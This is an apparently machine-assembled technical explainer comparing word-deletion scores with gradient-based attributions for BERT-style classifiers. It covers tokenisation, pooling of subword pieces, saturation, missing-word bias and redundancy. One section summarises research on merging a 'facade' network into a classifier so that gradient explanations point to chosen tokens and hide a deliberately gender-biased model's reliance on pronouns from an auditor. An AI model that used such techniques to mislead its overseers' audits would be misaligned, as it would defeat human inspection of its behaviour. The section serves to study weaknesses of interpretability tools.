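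Even within one text, scoring words by a label's logit can rank them differently than scoring them by its probability, because the probability also depends on the other labels' logits. Suppose the full text has logits of 2 for "negative" and −0.2 for "positive", so the probability of "negative" is 0.90. Removing one word lowers both logits by 1, which leaves the probability unchanged, so the word scores 1 by the "negative" logit and 0 by the probability. Removing another word leaves the "negative" logit at 2 but raises the "positive" logit to 1. The probability of "negative" falls to 0.73, so this word scores 0 by the logit and 0.17 by the probability.

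Zintgraf and colleagues found the same kind of difference in image classifiers. For a photograph of an elephant, the three most likely labels were all kinds of elephant. Before the softmax, the important regions looked similar for all three labels, but after it the ears stood out because they distinguished one kind from the others. The logit is better for finding evidence that the animal is an elephant, while the probability is better for finding why the classifier preferred one kind.

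A word's score also depends on the label being scored. Li and colleagues scored words for the correct label, as did Harbecke and Alt. Someone debugging a wrong prediction may want scores for the predicted label instead. Harbecke and Alt point out that when the outputs are probabilities, a word's scores over all labels add up to zero. For example, "unaffable" scores +0.50 for "negative" and −0.50 for "positive".

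### What counts as one word

Deletion leaves the user to decide what counts as a word, and the model's tokeniser is little help. According to Apache OpenNLP's *Class BertTokenizer*, BERT's first stage makes every punctuation mark a separate unit. "Don't" becomes "don", an apostrophe and "t", though few readers would want a separate score for "t". "Third-degree" also becomes three units.

Splitting at spaces keeps "don't" and "third-degree" whole, but it leaves punctuation attached to words. If the review ended with a full stop, the last item on the list would be "unaffable.", and deleting it would remove the full stop too. Stripping punctuation from the ends of words avoids this.

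Some language tools split "don't" into "do" and "n't", which allows a separate score for the negation. But no set of BERT's pieces matches "n't", because its first letter is inside the piece "don". Deleting "n't" therefore means removing the letters from the text and tokenising again. This also replaces the piece "don" with "do", so the score for "n't" includes the effect of that change.

Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a separate program has to find the words before they can be deleted. BERT's code puts spaces around every Chinese character before applying WordPiece, according to a copy of its documentation on wdk-docs, so a two-character word is split into two units. Two segmentation programs may disagree about where a word ends, and the scores for the same classifier would then differ.

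When a word occurs more than once, a program can delete one occurrence at a time or all of them together. TextFooler deletes one at a time, which suits a program that edits one position at a time. An auditor who wants to know whether a person's name affected a decision should remove every occurrence at once, since a single remaining mention may be enough to keep the output the same. In either case, the program should delete by position, because a search-and-replace that removes "the" would also turn "other" into "or".

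### Positions, length limits and resplit words

Erasing a word moves every later piece forward and gives it a different position vector. If we erase "The", all the other pieces and the separator move one place, while erasing "unaffable" moves only the separator. The deletion score therefore includes the effect of these shifts, and erasing an early word tends to shift more of the text. Hase and colleagues note that the attention mask avoids the shifts because the remaining pieces keep their positions.

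Long texts cause a more serious problem. BERT accepts at most 512 positions, and two go to special tokens, which leaves 510 for pieces of text. Tokenisers can cut off the rest automatically. The documentation for the BERT tokeniser in xmodaler, a software library, gives the effective limit as the smaller of the user's setting and the model's own maximum. Suppose a review has 600 pieces and "unaffable" is near the start. In the full run, the classifier reads pieces 1 to 510. Erasing the three pieces of "unaffable" moves pieces 511 to 513 inside the limit. If they include the word "refund", the probability of "negative" may rise, and "unaffable" could get a score below zero. Erasing a one-piece word would let in only one new piece, so the number of pieces in a word affects its score after all.

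Words beyond the limit have the opposite problem. Deleting them changes nothing, so they score exactly zero and appear unimportant, even though the classifier never received them. This affects real datasets, such as the news articles in one of Jin and colleagues' tests, which averaged 885 words. An article of that length has at least 885 pieces, so more than 40% of it would not fit. Shortening the text once, at a word boundary, before making the word list solves both problems. Every later version is then shorter than the limit, and nothing new can enter.

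Retokenising can also change how the remaining words are split. This is rare with WordPiece, which splits each word separately. Erasing "host" leaves un, ##aff, ##able as they were, provided the program keeps a space between the neighbouring words. Thai is an exception because it is written without spaces between words. Removing a word joins its neighbours, and the longest-match rule may then split them differently.

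RoBERTa and some other models use byte-level BPE, a subword method that treats the space before a word as part of the word. The first word of a text usually has no space before it, so the tokeniser encodes it differently than it would elsewhere (Hugging Face, *Source code for transformers.tokenization_roberta*). In *bart tokenizer tokenises same word differently*, a programmer posting as andrea found that the tokeniser of BART, a related model, kept "Thames" whole in the middle of a text but split it into "Th" and "ames" at the start. Erasing "Muddy" from "Muddy Thames water" moves "Thames" to the front and splits it, so the score for "Muddy" includes the effect of the split. Even a word that stays whole gets a different vocabulary entry, and so a different embedding, when it becomes first.

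One solution is to put a space in front of the text in every run, including the one on the full text. This keeps the pieces the same, but the output on the full text may change slightly if the classifier's training texts had no such space. Another is to hide the word with the attention mask or replace it with a special token, so that no other word becomes first. A double space left by a deletion can also add a piece with byte-level BPE, though BERT's tokeniser ignores it.

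### Deleting pieces instead of words

This assumes that step 3 removes a whole word. Some programs remove one piece at a time, and papers don't always make the difference clear. Pham and colleagues, for example, define the method for a "token" but often write "word". If the pieces are removed separately, "unaffable" again has three scores, and the pooling problem returns.

Deleting one piece can also turn the word into another word. Removing un from "unaffable" (un, ##aff, ##able) leaves "affable", which means the opposite, and removing ##aff leaves "unable". If the program removes ##aff from the list of pieces without retokenising, the model receives un, ##able, which BERT's tokeniser would not produce because "unable" has its own entry in the vocabulary.

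Suppose the probability of "negative" is 0.15 without un, 0.80 without ##aff and 0.70 without ##able. Since the full text's probability is 0.90, these invented values give piece scores of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.20. Their sum is 1.05, their maximum is 0.75 and their mean is 0.35. None of these equals the 0.50 from deleting the whole word, because the effect of removing three pieces together is not determined by the effects of removing each one alone. Zintgraf and colleagues found something similar when they removed square patches of different sizes from images. The results for large patches weren't simply averages of the results for small ones.

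### A recent use in construction safety

Deletion scores are still in use. Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026), in *AISA*, describe a system that helps highway construction crews learn from past accidents. A pretrained text encoder turns an accident report into 768 numbers, and small neural networks use these to assign standard codes for the event, the source and nature of the injury, and the body part affected. To explain a code, the system removes each word in turn, encodes the shortened report, and measures the drop in the probability of the code that ranked first. This is D with probability as the output. The networks share one encoder, so the system can score a word for every type of code by encoding the shortened report once.

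In the example Smetana and colleagues show, the words that mattered for the event included "machine" and "struck". The words that mattered were "natural gas line" and "explosion" for the source of the injury, "third-degree" and "burns" for its nature, and "face", "arm" and "hand" for the part of the body. The researchers take this as a sign that the networks respond to the meaning of the report rather than to a shared shortcut, though they describe the scores as "purely for exploratory purposes". The example shows that different codes depend on different words. It is weaker evidence that the networks respond to meaning, because a classifier that only matched keywords would also give "burns" a high score for a burn injury.

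## Why pooled gradients and deletion disagree

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) note in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* that researchers often justify gradient scores as an approximation to deletion that takes less compute. The approximation comes from the Taylor expansion, which estimates a function's value at one point from its derivatives at another. For a word split into several pieces, the expansion supports one pooling rule over the others and shows where the estimate fails.

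### Gradients as an estimate of deletion

Stack the embeddings of a word's pieces into one long vector e, which for "unaffable" has 2,304 numbers. Let b be whatever a removal operator puts in its place. Let g be the gradient at e, and H the matrix of second derivatives there (the Hessian), which describes how each number in g changes as each number in e changes. If the rest of the text stays fixed, then

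f(e) − f(b) = g·(e − b) − ½(e − b)ᵀH(e − b) + higher terms

The left side is the deletion score for an operator that replaces the word's embeddings with b. When b is zero, the first term on the right is g·e, which equals the sum of gradient times input over the pieces because e is their embeddings placed end to end. Among the usual pooling rules, only the sum is a first-order estimate of the effect of removing the whole word. The mean divides that estimate by three, a factor that does not appear in the expansion, and the maximum keeps the estimate for only one of the three pieces.

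*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order estimate of the change in the output when the input is set to zero. *Photon* (2026), a method for speeding up language models that also process images, uses the same derivation to decide which visual tokens to discard.

The formula also helps decide which vectors to multiply by the gradient, a choice left open earlier. The right vector is e − b, which depends on the removal operator. If the operator zeroes the piece vectors and leaves the position and segment vectors in place, only the piece vectors belong in the product. If it puts a mask token in each position, the position and segment vectors cancel, and each piece contributes g·(T(piece) − T(mask)).

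This choice matters in BERT because the model rescales the sum of the three vectors at each position to a standard size before its first layer, a step called layer normalisation. Multiplying the whole sum by 0.9 or 1.1 therefore leaves the output practically unchanged, so gradient times input on the sum is practically zero for every piece, however important the piece is. The problem does not arise with the piece vector alone or with the rescaled vectors.

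There is also an exact version of the formula. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show that setting one input number to zero changes the output by that number times its average slope on the way. For all the numbers in a word together, this becomes

f(e) − f(0) = e·∫₀¹ ∇f(αe) dα

where ∇f(αe) is the gradient after the word's embeddings have shrunk to a fraction α of their size. Gradient times input uses the slope at α = 1 instead of the average. The two agree if the slope hardly changes along the way, and otherwise they can be far apart.

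### Interactions between pieces

For "unaffable", H consists of nine blocks of 768 by 768 numbers. The three diagonal blocks describe how the slope for a piece changes as that piece changes. Single-piece words also have such a block, so gradients and deletion can disagree about "host" even though it needs no pooling. The other six describe how the slope for one piece depends on another piece. These interactions within a word exist only when the tokeniser has split it.

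Two toy functions illustrate how pieces can interact. Each function has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, one for each piece. An input is 1 when its piece is present and 0 when it is removed. The function x₁x₂ is 1 only if both pieces are present, and 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is 1 if at least one is present.

| At x₁ = x₂ = 1 | x₁x₂ | 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Sum of gradient times input | 2 | 0 |
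| Removing only x₁, or only x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Removing both | 1 | 1 |

In the first function, the sum is twice the effect of removing the word. The mean and the maximum both happen to give the correct value, 1. If the pieces worked independently, as in x₁ + x₂, removing both would lower the output by 2, and only the sum would be correct. In the second function, no pooling rule can recover the word's effect, because every piece scores zero, whether the score comes from a gradient or from deleting that piece alone.

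Subtracting the second-order term corrects the first-order estimate in both cases. For x₁x₂ the term is 1, and 2 − 1 = 1. For the other function it is −1, and 0 − (−1) = 1. With three pieces, this correction is no longer exact. For x₁x₂x₃ the first-order estimate and the second-order term are both 3, so subtracting gives 0, and a third-order term of 1 must be added to reach the correct answer, 1.

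In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) split a model's output into independent effects, one for each input, and interaction effects, one for each group of inputs. The function x₁x₂ has no independent effects and one interaction effect of 1. The other function expands to x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, so it has two independent effects of 1 and an interaction effect of −1.

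Deleting a whole word removes every effect that involves any of its pieces, so each effect counts once. Adding up single-piece deletion scores counts an interaction once for each piece of the word that takes part in it, so x₁x₂ gets 1 + 1 = 2. In the second function, the interaction of −1 counts twice and cancels both independent effects.

In the product x₁x₂, gradient times input includes the interaction in the score of each piece. The slope for x₁ is x₂, so the score for x₁ is x₁x₂, and the score for x₂ is the same. Summing the two scores therefore counts the interaction twice. Deng and colleagues describe the method as leaving interactions out because it treats the model as linear, but that isn't quite what happens here.

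Switching to another standard piece score does not avoid the problem. Ancona and colleagues studied gradient times input, integrated gradients, single-input deletion and two related methods. They proved that, for groups of every size, the scores of the inputs in a group add up to the effect of removing the group only if the model behaves linearly. One number per input cannot also represent the inputs' combined effects. A shallow network that they trained on film reviews behaved almost linearly, and there all the methods nearly agreed.

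BERT-like models are not linear in this sense. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) measured interactions between words in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify sentiment. In "painfully funny", the two words had a large positive interaction, even though "painfully" might sound negative on its own. Pieces of a single word, such as ##aff, mean little without their neighbours, so one would expect them to interact at least as strongly, but the DistilBERT examples only show interactions between words and don't test this.

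### Saturation

The second toy function is an example of saturation, in which an output has reached its limit and small changes to the input no longer affect it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a version built from the kind of unit found in many neural networks. The output rises with x₁ + x₂ until the total reaches 1, then stays at 1. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero and removing either input alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

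This version is harder to correct than the smooth one. The function is flat around the actual input, so all its derivatives there are zero, and no Taylor correction computed at that point can account for the drop.

Deleting whole words solves saturation within a word but not between words. If x₁ and x₂ are two pieces of the same word, deleting that word gives the correct score of 1, but if they are separate words, deleting either one alone gives a score of zero.

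Transformers can saturate in their attention layers as well as at the output. Attention weights come from a softmax, which is nearly flat when one weight is close to 1. Suppose the CLS position gives "host" an attention weight of 0.999. A small change in the attention score for "host" barely changes that weight, so almost no gradient reaches the score. But hiding "host" with the attention mask cuts the weight from 0.999 to 0.

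The same thing happens with very small weights. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) explains that a small weight α becomes large only after the underlying score changes by about log(1/α), which is about 6.9 for a weight of 0.001.

It is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from attention. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports a claim by Edin and colleagues that saturated attention is a major reason why gradient attribution fails in language models. Their remedy makes the softmax less steep when computing gradients but leaves the model's output unchanged. However, *Whose Effect Is It?* found that attention weights mattered little when a whole internal state of a model was replaced, since 0.90 of the effect remained with those weights frozen. This doesn't refute the claim, because replacing an internal state differs from deleting a word.

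A second-order correction can still help when the function is curved but not flat. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) studies a gradient shortcut for estimating the effect of replacing one internal vector with another, which has the same Taylor expansion. Its theory predicts large errors where the second-order term dominates. On a task that swaps the names in a sentence, it predicts a high error for Pythia-410M and a low one for GPT-2. The basic correction takes two backward passes instead of the plain gradient's one. If this prediction about the two models is right, how well a gradient score approximates deletion depends on the model as well as the text, so a good match on one classifier is weak evidence that another will match well.

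### Why integrated gradients sometimes matches deletion

Integrated gradients can detect a change that the slope at the real input misses, as in the earlier example with the logit gap. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. When Potts (2022) tested this function on its flat part in a Stanford course notebook, gradient times input gave 0 and integrated gradients gave 1.

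For the two toy functions, the baseline is zero and both pieces move together from 0 to 1, so x₁ = x₂ = α. The slope for each piece is α in x₁x₂ and 1 − α in 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂). Both slopes average ½ along this path, so each piece scores ½ in both functions. The total is 1, which equals the effect of removing both pieces.

The match is exact because only the word being scored changes along the path, from absent to present. Integrated gradients normally changes every word in the text at once. Suppose a second word has one piece, y, and the output is x₁x₂y, with all three equal to 1. Removing the first word lowers the output by 1. If all three values instead rise together as α goes from 0 to 1, the slope for x₁ is α², which averages ⅓. The first word then gets ⅓ + ⅓ = ⅔ and the second gets ⅓. The scores still add up to the total change, but integrated gradients divides the interaction between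 the two words, while the deletion score for the first word includes all of it.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) moves one word at a time from the mask token's embedding to the word's own embedding, keeping the other words fixed. Before a final rescaling, the word's score equals the output on the full text minus the output with that word masked, which is the deletion score when removing a word means replacing it with the mask token. A user who needs only that number could get it from one extra run of the model, without gradients. The formula treats each word as one vector, so all three pieces of "unaffable" have to move together. If a program moves them separately, it computes three single-piece deletion scores, which again raises the problem of how to pool them.

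If every word's score matches its deletion score, the scores no longer add up to the total change in the model's output between a fully masked text and the real one. Enguehard measured this gap using BERT and 50 steps along each path. It was 4.82 for the one-word-at-a-time method and 0.304 for ordinary integrated gradients.

Even when the total is exact, the shares of individual words can mislead. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) points out that integrated gradients can give a token too little credit if the path lies mostly in flat regions or misses where the token would have changed the output. HETA's own scores also include second-derivative information and the effect of masking.

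### Erasing a word has no derivative

So far b has been a vector that replaces the word, but deleting a word leaves nothing in its place. "The host was unaffable" fills eight positions, or 6,144 numbers, and "The host was" fills five, or 3,840. No text lies partway between eight positions and five, so there is no path to differentiate along. Derivatives with respect to the embeddings of "unaffable" also don't reflect the separator's change of position.

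The difference between an erasure score and the pooled gradient therefore has two parts:

D(erased) − g·e = [f(zeroed) − f(erased)] + [D(zeroed) − g·e]

The first bracket compares two ways of removing the word, and the second bracket is the error of the Taylor estimate. Including higher derivatives can reduce only the second bracket. The first can be large, as it was in Harbecke and Alt's film review example.

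A zero vector may also be a poor stand-in for an absent word. De Cao and colleagues object that using it assumes zero carries no information, and they learn a replacement vector instead. Enguehard similarly argues that the zero vector could lie close to the embedding of a word with a specific meaning.

The attention mask offers a better continuous version of deletion. A program can use a weight to gradually reduce a piece's visibility from full to none, and the output has a derivative with respect to that weight. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) gives every token such a weight, with 0 for included and 1 for deleted. It estimates all the leave-one-out scores together and computes only a few exactly. If the pieces of a word shared one weight, the word would have a single derivative. This derivative would still be a local slope, and the remaining words would keep their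 old positions, so it would not estimate erasure exactly either.

### A report that the two methods agree

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) define a word's importance as its deletion score, then approximate that score with gradient times input. They use the approximation in all their experiments because, they write, "it selects the same words for removal as an exhaustive search".

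This agreement is weaker evidence for BERT than it sounds, because the models tested did not split words into pieces. One answered questions about a passage, and another judged whether one sentence followed from another. Both started from GloVe, a table with one vector for each word. The third answered questions about images and read the question with an LSTM. In all three, the gradient score was already a word score, so the agreement doesn't test any pooling rule or the effect of interactions between pieces.

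The claim also covers only the choice of the lowest-scoring word, because the experiments repeatedly removed that word for as long as the prediction stayed the same. Two methods can choose the same word to remove and still rank different words as most important. Feng and colleagues give no figure for how often the choices matched.

Other results in the same paper suggest strong interactions between words. Removing low-scoring words shortened the inputs to an average of 2.27, 1.50 and 2.30 words in the three tasks without changing the predictions, although people could often no longer give the correct answer. The deletion scores also shifted as words were removed. In one question about a company that won a free advertisement, removing a single low-scoring word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. In a linear model, removing one word would leave the scores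 of the others unchanged.

### Changing the gradients without changing the predictions

People can also deliberately make gradients misleading. A function's slope at a point is weak evidence of its values elsewhere. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001, but can change its slope by as much as 10. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to BERT classifiers in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*.

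"Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable" describes a small second network, called a facade, trained to have large gradients on chosen words while giving every label about the same probability. The facade is merged with a normal BERT classifier by combining the weights layer by layer and adding the outputs. The normal classifier determines the merged model's predictions, but the facade dominates the merged model's gradients. One facade targeted the first token of the text, and another targeted common function words such as "the".

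On film-review sentences, the original model's accuracy was 92.7%. It was 92.8% after merging with the first-token facade and 92.2% with the function-word one. Wang and colleagues also compared individual predictions and found that the merged and original models agreed on 99% of the sentiment examples and 98% of those in a sentence-pair task. The share of sentiment texts in which the top-scoring token was one of the targets changed as follows:

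| Method | First token, before | First token, after | Function words, before | Function words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8.3% | 99.5% | 13.9% | 97.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Integrated gradients was mostly robust to the facade because its scores must add up to a difference between two outputs, and the facade hardly changes the outputs. But when Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients before merging it with the facade, integrated gradients ranked the first token highest in 47.8% of texts.

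The manipulation could also hide bias from an auditor. Wang and colleagues built a deliberately gender-biased classifier that labelled biographies as those of surgeons or physicians. In the original model, gradient scores for gendered pronouns such as "he" and "her" were 15.2% above the average for all tokens. In the model merged with the function-word facade, they were 55.9% below it.

Someone has to engineer these worst cases, so they don't show that ordinary BERT gradients are this misleading. Wang and colleagues expect methods that use only a model's outputs to be unaffected, though they add that other attacks can fool some of those methods. They did not test deletion. Deletion scores should change little if the merged model also gives nearly the same probabilities on texts with a word missing, but the 99% and 98% agreement is between predictions on complete texts.

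## Where deletion scores mislead: unnatural sentences and redundant words

A deletion score accurately measures the difference between the classifier's outputs with and without a word, but people usually read it as the weight the classifier gave to that word, which can be misleading. The output may change only because the shortened sentence is unnatural. Or it may stay the same because another word in the text provides the same information.

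### Sentences with a hole

Classifiers learn mostly from complete sentences, so a sentence with a word missing is often out-of-distribution (unlike the training data), and a classifier's output on it is hard to predict. Harbecke and Alt imagine a sentiment classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" as positive, but deleting almost any word makes the sentence ungrammatical and flips the label, so even "a" gets a high score. In a negative review, the words that matter would get low scores, because the classifier would still label the sentence negative without them.

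*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example. A classifier assigned a probability of 0.979 to its prediction for "It's also, clearly, great fun". Replacing the second comma with the padding token lowered that probability to 0.890, so the comma's score was the difference, 0.089.

Deletion scores can misrank words because deleting some words disturbs the classifier more than deleting others. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the ranking unchanged. But "The host unaffable" is more broken than "host was unaffable", so "was" may outrank "The" for that reason alone.

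Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study missingness bias, in which missing parts of an input push a model towards a particular label. To measure it, they compare how often a model predicts each label on complete inputs and on inputs with random parts removed. In their experience, the severity of the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is removed, so deleting one word from a long review should cause relatively little bias.

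Hase and colleagues argue that the deeper problem is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, and a deletion score may not. For a given trained model, the change in input does cause the change in output, since nothing else changes. But suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. Every score subtracts the output for a lone mask token, which was not among the training examples. That output depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings, so a different random seed could change all the scores.

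### Averaging over replacements

Input marginalisation, the remedy that Kim and colleagues propose, fills the gap instead of leaving it. Like Harbecke and Alt's method, described earlier, it subtracts the average output over a language model's replacements for the word:

M(wⱼ) = f(t) − Σᵥ q(v) f(t with v in place of wⱼ)

Here q(v) is the probability that BERT assigns to v in the empty position, given the rest of the text. Harbecke and Alt estimate the average from 100 random draws per token and subtract probabilities. Kim and colleagues average over every candidate with a likelihood above 0.00001, then subtract log-odds.

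In the "great fun" example, replacing the comma with "not" cut the probability from 0.979 to 0.457. But BERT gave "not" a likelihood of only 0.002, so it lowers the average by about 0.002 × (0.979 − 0.457), or 0.001. Another candidate, "a", had a likelihood of 0.009 and barely changed the probability (0.977), so neither candidate makes the comma look important.

The first results for marginalisation were encouraging. Kim and colleagues used the film-review dataset SST-2, which tags individual words by sentiment, to check the scores of neutral words in 500 explanations. These scores averaged 0.053 with marginalisation and 0.175 with the padding token.

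Harbecke and Alt found that their gap-filling scores had an average correlation with plain deletion scores of 0.60 on a task that compares two sentences, 0.52 on film reviews and 0.25 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The low correlation on the grammar task is unsurprising, because deleting a word often changes whether a sentence is grammatical. These correlations show that filling the gap changes the scores, but not which scores are better.

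Words split into several pieces are harder to replace. BERT fills each mask token with one piece, so a single mask in place of "unaffable" allows only one-piece replacements. Three masks allow "not very kind" but not "rude" on its own. Kim and colleagues extend the formula to several tokens by multiplying conditional probabilities. For a pair, they multiply the likelihood of one token by the likelihood of the other given the first. With ten candidates per position, a three-piece word has 1,000 combinations, and with BERT's whole vocabulary it has about 28 trillion.

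Replacing one piece at a time avoids the combinations but leaves three scores to pool. It also makes each piece easy to guess from its neighbours, as with "souvenir" in the first section.

### A re-test on three datasets

Kim and colleagues compared marginalisation with replacing the token with a padding or unknown token, but not with erasing it. Pham and colleagues added that comparison and used six tests. Their BERT classifiers covered film reviews (SST, about 20 tokens each), sentence pairs (e-SNLI, about 24) and questions about passages (MultiRC, about 299). They did not run every test on every dataset.

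Two of the tests use a deletion curve, which tracks the output as tokens are removed in order of their scores, up to 20% of them. A small area under the curve means that the output fell quickly. One test deletes the tokens, and the other replaces them with BERT's top guess.

Two more tests remove or replace the top-scoring tokens in all the examples, then train new classifiers on the altered data. If the new classifiers have low accuracy, those tokens carried useful information. The fifth test compares the top-scoring words with words that people highlighted, using F1, which combines the share of top-scoring words that people highlighted with the share of highlighted words that scored near the top. The sixth randomises the classifier's last layer and checks whether the scores change, as they should if they depend on the classifier.

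| Test | Data | Better result | Plain deletion | Marginalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area, tokens deleted | SST-2 | lower | 0.4241 | 0.4732 |
| Area, tokens deleted | e-SNLI | lower | 0.2506 | 0.3912 |
| Area, tokens replaced by BERT | SST-2 | lower | 0.5065 | 0.4922 |
| Area, tokens replaced by BERT | e-SNLI | lower | 0.3328 | 0.2816 |
| Retrained accuracy, 10% deleted | SST-2 | lower | 74.59% | 76.22% |
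| Retrained accuracy, 10% replaced | SST-2 | lower | 76.79% | 77.36% |
| F1 with human highlights | SST | higher | 0.534 | 0.519 |
| F1 with human highlights (three annotators agree) | e-SNLI | higher | 0.521 | 0.457 |
| F1 with human highlights | MultiRC | higher | 0.232 | 0.093 |
| Scores that change sign after randomising | SST-2 | higher | 71.4% | 62.3% |
| Scores that change sign after randomising | e-SNLI | higher | 56.1% | 49.6% |

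Each method does better on the deletion curve that uses its own operation. For plain deletion, this follows partly from how the score is defined. The top-scoring token is the one whose removal lowers the output most, so no other method can do better at the first step of a curve that deletes tokens. Marginalisation has a similar advantage when BERT supplies the replacements.

Pham and colleagues conclude that the original claim for marginalisation rested on a biased test. They say the same bias affects related measures, such as sufficiency (how well the top words alone preserve the prediction) and comprehensiveness (how far the output falls without them). The bias should also affect comparisons between deletion and gradients.

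Retraining gives only weak evidence that deletion identifies important words better than marginalisation does. Pham and colleagues compared the two methods six times, with 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens either deleted or replaced. Deletion's advantage was statistically significant only when 10% of tokens were deleted (p = 0.037), and marginalisation did slightly better in two of the other five comparisons. Both methods did find words that mattered, since accuracy stayed higher, at 89.22%, when a random 10% of tokens were deleted instead.

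Deletion matched human highlights better than marginalisation did, most clearly on the long MultiRC passages, but people may highlight words that the classifier ignored. On SST, marginalisation was more precise (0.513 against 0.476) but found fewer of the highlighted words (0.525 against 0.608). The re-test therefore gives no good reason to prefer marginalisation, but it supports plain deletion less strongly than the number of wins suggests.

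### Why predictable words score near zero

One of the sentence pairs in the re-test contains "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff". When "hot" is masked, BERT assigns it a probability of 0.9997. The average over replacements is then 0.9997 times the original output plus 0.0003 times the average output for all the other words. The score for "hot", which is the difference in probability between the original output and this average, therefore can't exceed 0.0003, whatever the classifier outputs for the other words. "Air" and "balloons" have probabilities of 0.9877 and 0.9628, so their scores can't exceed about 0.012 and 0.037.

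These limits come from BERT's guesses, not from the classifier. Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer three times, and the scores of these words stayed near zero each time. Log-odds can magnify small differences when a prediction is very confident, but a word as predictable as "hot" still scores close to zero.

The classifier may depend on seeing "hot", even though a language model could guess the word from "air balloons". The redundancy of "hot" in that phrase is a property of English, not of the classifier, so it doesn't justify the low score.

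Predictable tokens are common. BERT's top prediction was the original token 49% of the time on SST, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC, with an average likelihood of 0.81 to 0.86 in those cases. Marginalisation therefore limits the score of a typical predictable token to less than 0.2.

Deleting a token also did less damage than the argument about broken sentences suggests. It lowered accuracy by 3.52 percentage points on SST, 4.92 on e-SNLI and 1.10 on MultiRC, while replacing a token lowered it by 2.20, 4.86 and 0.24. Pham and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that single deletions need realistic replacements. But accuracy is a coarse measure because it counts only wrong labels. Deleting the comma that scored 0.089 didn't change the label, though a shift of that size could change how the words in a review rank by importance.

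### Making missing words familiar

Another remedy is to train the classifier on texts with missing words. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training example, which keeps the original label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. On average across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 percentage points. It raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points.

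Without this training, the choice of removal operator mattered much more. When Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens at random, accuracy fell least with the mask token or the attention mask. Marginalisation was often more than 10 points worse than the best operator. Kim and colleagues had left the mask token out of their comparison because, they argued, it never appears in a classifier's training, but it was one of the safest choices here, at least when many tokens are missing.

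Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, vary the amount of masking more widely. They leave half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they pick a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of its tokens. With RoBERTa on 16 datasets, they found no loss of accuracy on complete texts, although training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. The larger RoBERTa model sometimes failed to train properly on two artificial question-answering tasks.

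When every token is masked, a classifier can do little better than guess the most common label. Ordinary classifiers were less accurate than that guess, while classifiers trained on masked text were about as accurate. In a statistical test of the models' internal vectors, masked texts consistently counted as familiar input only after training on masked text.

Madsen and colleagues then masked tokens in order of importance and compared the drop in performance with the drop from masking tokens at random. On SST-2, deletion scores beat random order by 51.6 points and integrated gradients beat it by 31.8, while gradient times input was 3.7 points worse than random. On one of the artificial tasks, deletion and integrated gradients were nearly equal, at 40.2 and 40.3.

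Both these scores and the test relied on masking tokens, so the bias that Pham and colleagues found may have helped deletion here too. The results also don't show that masked training itself improved the scores, because Madsen and colleagues did not run the same test on ordinary classifiers, where they consider it invalid.

Both training methods produce a new classifier, and the scores apply to that new classifier. The methods suit a developer who has not yet trained a model, but not an auditor who must explain one already in use.

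Sridhar and colleagues offer a correction that takes less computation and leaves the model unchanged. It replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a small matrix and b is a vector, with six numbers in total for two labels. They fit W and b so that the corrected prediction on an input with missing parts matches the original prediction on the complete input. They tested the correction on medical images, tables, and exam questions answered by the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It reduced the bias, often by more than retraining did.

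The correction may have less effect when deletion is used to rank the words of one text. Adding b shifts the logits by the same amount whichever word is missing, so only W can change the ranking.

### Two words that each suffice

The other fault has nothing to do with strange sentences. Suppose a classifier reads "The film was dull and boring" and needs only one of the two adjectives to call it negative. With invented probabilities:

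| Text | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| The film was dull and boring | 0.90 |
| The film was and boring | 0.90 |
| The film was dull and | 0.90 |
| The film was and | 0.10 |

"Dull" and "boring" both have deletion scores of zero, the same as "the", although together they account for 0.80 of the output. This is the saturation between words described in the previous section. The same problem can occur when a review repeats "boring".

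A score of zero correctly shows that removing "dull" would not change the prediction, but it misleads someone who wants to know what evidence the classifier used. *MinShap* (2026) draws this distinction for predictive models in general, explaining that a feature can contribute substantially to a prediction and still be redundant because other features contain the same information.

Several methods recover the missing 0.80, but they divide it differently:

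| Method | "dull" | "boring" |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word | 0 | 0 |
| Deleting the pair | 0.80 for both together | 0.80 for both together |
| Rescoring, with "dull" removed first | 0 | 0.80 |
| Shapley values | 0.40 | 0.40 |
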